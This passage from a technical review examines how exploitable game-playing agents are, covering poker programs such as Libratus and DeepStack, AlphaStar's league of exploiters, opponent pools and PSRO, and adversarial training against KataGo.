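where P is the pot, f the chance that the program folds, and w LBR's chance of winning if it doesn't. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and LBR wins 40% of the time, so checking is worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold half its hands, and LBR beats the rest 30% of the time, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5. LBR therefore bets.

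Lisý and Bowling ran LBR for 50,000 deals, each played from both seats, against four competition programs and one program that did not group cards. The table shows LBR's winnings in mBB per hand against all of these except the oldest competition program, when LBR only called in the first two rounds and chose its own bets after that.

| Bets available to LBR | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Program without card grouping |
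|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot-sized and all-in | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Sizes in the program's own model | 4,789 | not tested | not tested | −536 |
| 56 sizes | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Every competition program lost more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 competition. The top three programs in that competition were less than 24 mBB apart in their matches with each other.

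Against Hyperborean, LBR won 4,789 mBB using only the bets in Hyperborean's own model, and adding bet sizes from outside the model did not increase its winnings. Training had covered all of those betting sequences, so grouping the cards caused the loss. This is the clearest measured case of an agent that is badly exploitable in situations it trained on. However, Hyperborean's training opponent also grouped its cards, so some of the loss may come from strategies that training left out.

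The program without card grouping modelled every hand but only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. An exact best response limited to those sizes won 90 mBB per hand from it. Local best response (LBR), when allowed 56 sizes, won at least 2,403. When the program treated each unmodelled bet as one of the two nearest modelled sizes, chosen at random, it still lost about 1,981. Most of its exploitability therefore came from unvisited states.

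LBR can miss a weakness entirely. It lost 536 mBB per hand to the ungrouped program, while an exact best response limited to the same bets won 90. LBR also did much worse when it could bet from the first round, because it bet too early. Timbers and colleagues point out that LBR sometimes wins less when it has more bets to choose from.

### Solving the game again during play

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands in January 2017. Like earlier programs, it started from a strategy for a simplified model of the game. It used this strategy directly in the first two betting rounds, where the model was detailed. From the third round on, it built and solved a finer model of the rest of the hand during play, which reduced the approximation error from grouping similar situations together.

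Re-solving part of a hand is harder in poker than in Go, where a program can analyse the current board without considering how the game got there. A poker program has to estimate which hands its opponent would reach this point with, and the opponent can profit by reaching it with different ones. Libratus limited this risk by looking for a new strategy against which the opponent could earn no more with any hand than against the original strategy.

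Re-solving also let Libratus handle unvisited states when an opponent reached them. In the later rounds, if an opponent bet an amount outside the original model, Libratus solved a new model that included that exact amount, instead of rounding the bet to a size it already had. In tests on smaller games, this led to far lower exploitability than rounding.

In the first two rounds, too much of the hand remained for Libratus to re-solve it during play, so it still rounded bets there. Each night, a program picked out bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any modelled size. It computed responses to these and added them to the strategy for the following days. This is also a repair for unvisited states, like the cyclic positions that KataGo's developers added after players found them. But bet sizes are much simpler to cover than cyclic fights. A response to one size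 is also reasonable against nearby sizes, so a few additions can cover most of what opponents might try.

DeepStack, a program from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, also beat professionals at no-limit hold'em. It re-solved the game at every decision, looking a limited distance ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of later play. LBR lost more than 350 mBB per hand against it, a far better result for DeepStack than the competition programs achieved. This doesn't prove that DeepStack has no weakness, because LBR also lost to the ungrouped program when LBR used only modelled bets.

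### Neural networks in games small enough to check

CFR with a table stores every decision separately, so it doesn't generalise between them. To study self-play with neural networks, Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast code that calculates exact exploitability in five mid-sized games. The games include Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They have between 6 million and 27 million decision points, compared with 936 in Leduc hold'em.

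In about 7,000 training runs, simple methods that adjust a policy network directly through self-play did at least as well as more elaborate methods based on game theory, but they still fell far short of an exact solution. On a scale where 1 means losing every game to the best response, one simple method reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden-move tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in a version of hidden-move Hex, as estimated using trained opponents. A tabular form of CFR reached 0.0016 and 0.0012 on the same games after 512 rounds.

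The cause can't be determined from the gap alone. Each network trained for 10 million steps, so it can have visited at most about a third of the 27 million decision points in the Hex game. Rudolph and colleagues' early experiments suggest that all the methods keep improving with more steps. Their strongest runs also used a much larger bonus for random play than standard software does. Random play widens coverage, but it also damps the cycling in which each strategy beats the last. *BluffJAX* (2026), which presents a set of fast simulators for such games, describes this cycling as worse when agents train on data they produce themselves.

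Later work has isolated two causes of the remaining error. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, traced some of it to noise in the training signal. Good strategies in these games are partly random, so a learner that judges an action by what happened next also counts the luck of later random choices. They made the signal more accurate by averaging over all the choices the players might have made. With the same number of training games, this lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% in three mid-sized games.

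The other cause is incomplete coverage. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) made the moves in small card games hard to carry out. To play a card, the agent had to walk across a grid to the right square in exactly 10 or 20 steps, and it forfeited the game if it missed. The strategy of the card game did not change, so the researchers could still compute exploitability exactly.

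In the 20-step version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful, and its exploitability stayed at about 6. Lanier and colleagues then started training games from situations in 1,000 recorded games, in which the players chose their cards at random but always walked to the right square. With the same network and the same amount of training, exploitability kept falling. In the version without walking, the two training methods had performed about equally well. Ordinary self-play had failed in the 20-step version because the agent almost never reached the situations it needed to learn from.

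This repair has a risk that does not arise in Go. Lanier and colleagues built a game in which the second player can't see the first player's move. When every training game started just after that move, and each possible move was equally common, the second player learned to expect the moves equally often. Real opponents don't choose that way, and exploitability settled above 0.7, while with ordinary self-play it came close to zero. Starting only half the games from recorded situations, and telling the network which kind of start each game had, removed most of the problem.

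For full no-limit hold'em, evidence about neural agents still comes mainly from matches. Fan and Farina trained an agent for about 63 hours on four graphics cards. Without look-ahead search, it beat a 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 mBB per hand over a million hands, with a margin of error of 19. The win is narrow, and such results reveal little about exploitability, as the history of Slumbot shows. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a varied pool of weak opponents to teach it to exploit them. It won more from weak players, including unfamiliar kinds, and did no worse against opponents who played an equilibrium strategy, but neither result measures its exploitability.

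## What a wider pool of opponents can and cannot fix

An opponent pool is the set of opponents an agent trains against. A wider pool gives the agent different positions to learn from, but it does not change what the agent's network can represent, what information the network receives, or which errors the training loss penalises.

In the earlier example, the misjudged positions made up 0.1% of training. New opponents might raise that share to 10%, which would put much more pressure on the network to correct the mistake. The exploit disappears if the network can learn the right value, but otherwise a later opponent gains as much from it as before.

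*The Power of Exploiter* (2021) proves a result under the same condition. A main player trains alongside an exploiter, whose only task is to attack the main player's weaknesses. The proof shows that the main player gets close to an equilibrium strategy in a number of games that does not grow with the number of states. But it assumes that the learner's function can nearly match the value of optimal play, and also the value of each strategy the main player might adopt against that strategy's best response. The exploiter supplies the data, but the network must already be able to fit it. The guarantee also covers only the number of games, because the method has no efficient way to do the computation.

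If poor coverage causes exploits, then training with varied opponents, exploiters and randomised starting positions should make an agent harder to beat, even for attackers it has never met. If approximation error causes them, the changes that should help, even with the same training opponents, are a different network, extra inputs, more accurate training targets, or more search during play, such as the re-solving that poker programs do.

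### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

Pools also have a use unrelated to either view. They can stop an agent from cycling endlessly between strategies, as happens in rock-paper-scissors when the agent trains only against its latest copy.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, breaks the cycle by training each new strategy against all the earlier ones, weighted equally. Suppose the pool starts with rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins. Against a pool of half rock and half paper, paper scores an average of 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so a second paper joins. Scissors and paper now both average a third of a point. If scissors joins, it is the best choice for the next two rounds, and then rock ties with it. The shares of the three strategies drift towards a third each, which is optimal play. In fictitious self-play, the opponents are saved copies of the agent's own network.

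The newest strategy may remain easy to beat even as the mixture of strategies approaches the equilibrium. So for the December 2018 matches, DeepMind drew AlphaStar's players from an equilibrium mixture of its trained agents, without using any agent twice.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) use the pool more selectively. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play every agent in the pool against every other and record the average results in a table.
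2. Treat the table as a small game, in which each player picks an agent, and compute its equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a new agent to do as well as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the pool.

With only rock in the pool, the new agent plays paper. With rock and paper in the pool, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next agent plays scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new agent can beat this mixture on average, so the method stops after three agents.

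In a large game, every new agent requires a full training run, which may miss the best response. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that developers with a limited budget must cut each run short, which fills the pool with under-trained agents, and that larger pools bring diminishing returns. PSRO can also stop too early, because failing to find a way to beat the mixture looks the same as there being no way to beat it.

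### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the league that trained the version of AlphaStar on the public servers. Every agent started from a network that imitated human players, which had learned from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The twelve agents had three different roles:

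- Three main agents, one for each race, were the ones that DeepMind tested against humans. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against the whole league. The other 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.
- Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents. One that was winning less than 20% of its games could first practise against older copies. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, it added a copy to the league and started again from the imitation network.
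- Six league exploiters trained against the whole league to find weaknesses that all its members shared. After adding a copy, each had a 25% chance of starting again.

When a main agent A played against the league, the system chose opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − P[A beats B])^p

where the positive number p controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose p is 1 and the league has 100 players. The main agent beats 99 of them in 99% of games and always loses to the last one, an exploiter. If it chose opponents equally often, it would meet the exploiter in 1% of games and could almost ignore it. Under this rule the exploiter has a weight of 1 and the others together have 0.99, so it appears in about half the games. Vinyals and colleagues designed the rule for this purpose, because an exploit is a strong but rare strategy. OpenAI Five's pool of past selves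 also favoured difficult opponents, but it had no exploiters.

### What the league's parts contributed

DeepMind tested parts of the design in smaller Protoss-versus-Protoss runs on one map. The table compares ways of choosing opponents for main agents alone. The last column shows the agent's win rate against the past version it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
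|---|---|---|
| Current copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past copies equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Past copies, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | about 70% |
| Half current copy, half difficult past copies | 1,540 | about 70% |

Past copies added almost nothing to the agent's strength, but they stopped it from forgetting how to beat its earlier versions. Training against past copies alone produced a much weaker agent, partly because it spent many games on opponents it already beat almost every time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* found a similar drop in strength in that card game. Against three test opponents, an agent trained against its current copy won 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% of games, while one trained against saved copies won 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The paper attributes the gap to a short training run, in which weaker opponents dilute the learning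 signal.

Exploiters made a bigger difference to AlphaStar. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues by matching each league's best mixture of agents against a rival's. Scores in these matchups rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

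Human games mattered more than exploiters did. An agent that started without human games reached a rating of 149, while one that only imitated humans reached 936. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units gets worse when it first tries aircraft, because it uses them badly. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well, so a pool of agents that started without human games would contain no good aircraft player to learn from.

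During training, AlphaStar's value network also received information about the opponent's hidden units, which made its estimates more accurate. In a test that kept the opponents fixed, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents whose value network received information only about their own side. The gain therefore did not come from a wider pool of opponents.

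None of these tests involved training a new adversary against the finished agent. The main agents did improve against held-out agents that DeepMind had trained to follow particular human strategies, which suggests that the league's benefits carried over to some unfamiliar opponents.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

As AlphaStar trained, its main exploiters won less often against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Two later projects at Tencent suggest that the exploiters may instead have become too weak to find the main agents' remaining flaws.

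*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a small copy of AlphaStar's league for games between Zerg players. This copy generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the league as a whole used few kinds of unit. Exploiters that restarted from the imitation network could not catch up with a main agent that never restarted.

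Han and colleagues therefore trained six more imitation networks, each on human games that featured a particular unit or plan, and started some exploiters from these networks. They also let exploiters continue from earlier exploiters that were still competitive. In week-long runs on the same hardware, the new league produced stronger main agents than the plain copy did. After 57 days and two further changes to training, the main agent won 35 of 36 games against four expert human players. None of the four played more than 13 games, which left little time to search for an exploit.

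Han and colleagues also wrote a few rules into the main agent's training without relying on the opponent pool, such as producing Overseers, which can detect hidden units, after seeing lurkers. Liu had found an AlphaStar game in which the agent kept attacking lurkers without building a detector. Han and colleagues argue that even against opponents who use lurkers, an agent needs an enormous number of games to learn such a rule, because the decisive choice comes up once in thousands of steps.

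Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, combined a better pool of opponents with a change to the network. The exploiters in their copy of AlphaStar's league showed the same decline. They gave each new exploiter one human build order to follow, either one the main agent often won with or one it could not yet carry out properly. They also added a component that predicts the opponent's hidden buildings and units, and rewarded the agent for scouting that improved the prediction.

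After five days of training, they played the main agents from all versions against each other. The table shows each version's win rate against its hardest opponent.

| Version | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | 6% |
| With exploiters following random human build orders | 12% |
| With opponent prediction | 19% |
| With exploiters following chosen build orders | 21% |
| With chosen build orders and opponent prediction | 50% |

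Better exploiters alone added 15 percentage points, opponent prediction alone added 13, and the two together added 44. This is the most direct evidence from StarCraft II that the two remedies fix different problems. An agent can meet a strategy many times in training and still fail to recognise it in time to respond. But the two remedies are not fully separated, because the scouting reward also changed which situations the agent visited.

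An average win rate is also a poor guide to an agent's worst case, as a ten-day comparison shows. The AlphaStar copy won 70% of its games on average against players from both leagues, but only 1% against the hardest one. The improved agent won 84% on average and 44% in the worst case. Those opponents included exploiters that had trained against a main agent while it was still changing. None had trained against the finished, frozen version, so a new adversary might do better.

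Huang and colleagues then asked three top professionals to play 20 games each against their agent and look for weaknesses. The agent won most of its early games, but its win rate fell as the players learned, and it finished with 32 wins in 60 games. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a method that beat it consistently. This is a much better test than a short match, but 20 games each may be too few to find a new attack, since Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat one KataGo network with an attack that already existed.

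### Pools against newly trained adversaries

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested pools more strictly. They trained an agent, called the protagonist, against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents against a frozen protagonist and training the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. They then froze the protagonist and trained new adversaries against it.

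In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a light beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to outperform an agent that had trained for 25 million steps by self-play. They needed almost twice as many steps against an agent trained with a pool of 80 opponents. Larger pools generally delayed the adversaries longer, though each increase helped less than the one before.

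But the protection took a lot of computation and didn't last. Every opponent trained for as long as the protagonist, so a pool of 80 used 81 times as much computation as self-play, or about 2 billion steps. The adversaries overcame the protection with less than 30 million steps, about 1.5% of that. With further training, adversaries eventually beat the pool-trained agents on average but did worse against the self-play agents. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play agents was unstable. Some agents trained by self-play alone were also hard to exploit.

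The second game, Simple Push, gave a better result. Two agents move around a plane with two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the target. Czempin and Gleave found no successful adversary until they let the agents send each other messages from a set of 50 symbols. The messages had no effect on the game, so a perfect player would ignore them, but an adversary could use them to confuse a self-play agent. Training with just two opponents made the agent much harder to exploit, and pools of 4, 8 or 16 were no better. Two opponents with different habits may have been enough to teach the agent that the messages meant nothing. The coverage view predicts this, though the game offers only a handful of broad strategies.

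In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), new exploiters trained against frozen agents had less success against most agents from leagues and PSRO than against an agent pretrained without an opponent. This comparison shows that training with opponents helps, but it doesn't measure how much a pool adds to ordinary self-play.

Self-play can also reduce exploitability without a pool. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that trained only against its current self. New adversaries gained about one point a round against an early version of Solly and steadily less against later ones. A fair test of whether a pool helps would therefore give the self-play agent as much computing power as the pool. Czempin and Gleave's self-play agents had 1/81 as much, although they argue that self-play gains little from further training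 once it has converged. No work discussed here has compared the two with equal computing power in a game as large as Go or StarCraft II.

### A diverse team in chess

Zahavy and colleagues gave AlphaZero more varied experience by changing the players' goals. One network played as ten different players, with an extra input specifying which one. Nine earned a bonus for reaching positions with the pieces on different squares from those their most similar teammate preferred. The tenth tried only to win. Together, the ten played as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

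In matches from 74 lopsided openings, the best single player was about 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. Choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the advantage to 50 points. The researchers made that choice from other games against the same AlphaZero in the same opening, so part of the extra 20 points came from knowing the opponent. The team also solved more puzzles. With 100 million positions of search per puzzle, and a rule that picked a player without seeing the solution, it improved on AlphaZero in every set listed here:

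| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Diverse team |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30.0% | 42.2% |
| Penrose | 45.3% | 49.7% |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0% | 77.6% |
| Lichess | 93.7% | 97.8% |

Zahavy and colleagues found that six ways of matching players for training worked about equally well, including PSRO, fictitious play and a rule under which each player met only itself. Chess may have few circles of strategies in which each beats the next, so choosing opponents carefully may help little. A wider range of positions can still help, and to that extent the experiment supports the coverage view. However, they did not train an adversary against the team, so the results do not show that it was harder to exploit.

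### The cost of finding weaknesses

The main objection to pools is that their opponents exploit only weaknesses somebody has already found. KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training produced networks that beat every attack they had practised against but lost to the next new one. Nine of the twelve agents training in AlphaStar's league were exploiters, but Grandmaster players still beat its main agents with the cannon rush, a well-known attack among human players.

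A fixed pool can even create a weakness, because an agent may specialise in beating its members. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one remedy for a game in which players meet repeatedly and look for patterns in each other's choices. The agent trains against 43 fixed programs and also against another agent that is still learning, which guards against exploitation by a similar learner. Murgoci and colleagues similarly kept old, possibly flawed copies of their poker agent in its pool alongside the strongest ones.

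Supporters of pools can also reply that a defence does not have to stop every attacker. Czempin and Gleave note that a developer who runs an agent on its own servers can limit how many games anyone plays against it, so a defence that doubles the number of games an attack needs may be enough. Such a limit would not protect KataGo, which anyone can download.

Cheaper exploiters would help in both cases. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up an exploiter's training by using the main agent's own opinion of the game. An ordinary exploiter may learn only at the end whether its moves worked. Theirs receives a reward after every move:

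reward = r − α · γ · max Q

Here r is the game's own reward, max Q is the main agent's estimate of its prospects if it plays its best reply, γ is the discount factor, and α is a small weight. The exploiter gains reward when this estimate falls. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and a boxing video game, this exploiter learned faster than one rewarded only for the final result.

However, the method could work badly against the exploits that matter most. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a cyclic attack, so an exploiter could not tell from those estimates that the attack was working. Bairamian and colleagues keep α small partly because the main agent's estimates may be wrong. In Connect Four, an exploiter that relied only on its opponent's estimates failed to learn.

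The number of opponents a pool needs also depends on the network. Czempin and Gleave think this number may depend more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many states it has. Human players treat cyclic attacks as one strategy, but KataGo's networks seem to learn the variants separately. A network that represented a loop as a single feature, or received it as one in its input, might therefore need only a few cyclic attackers in its pool.
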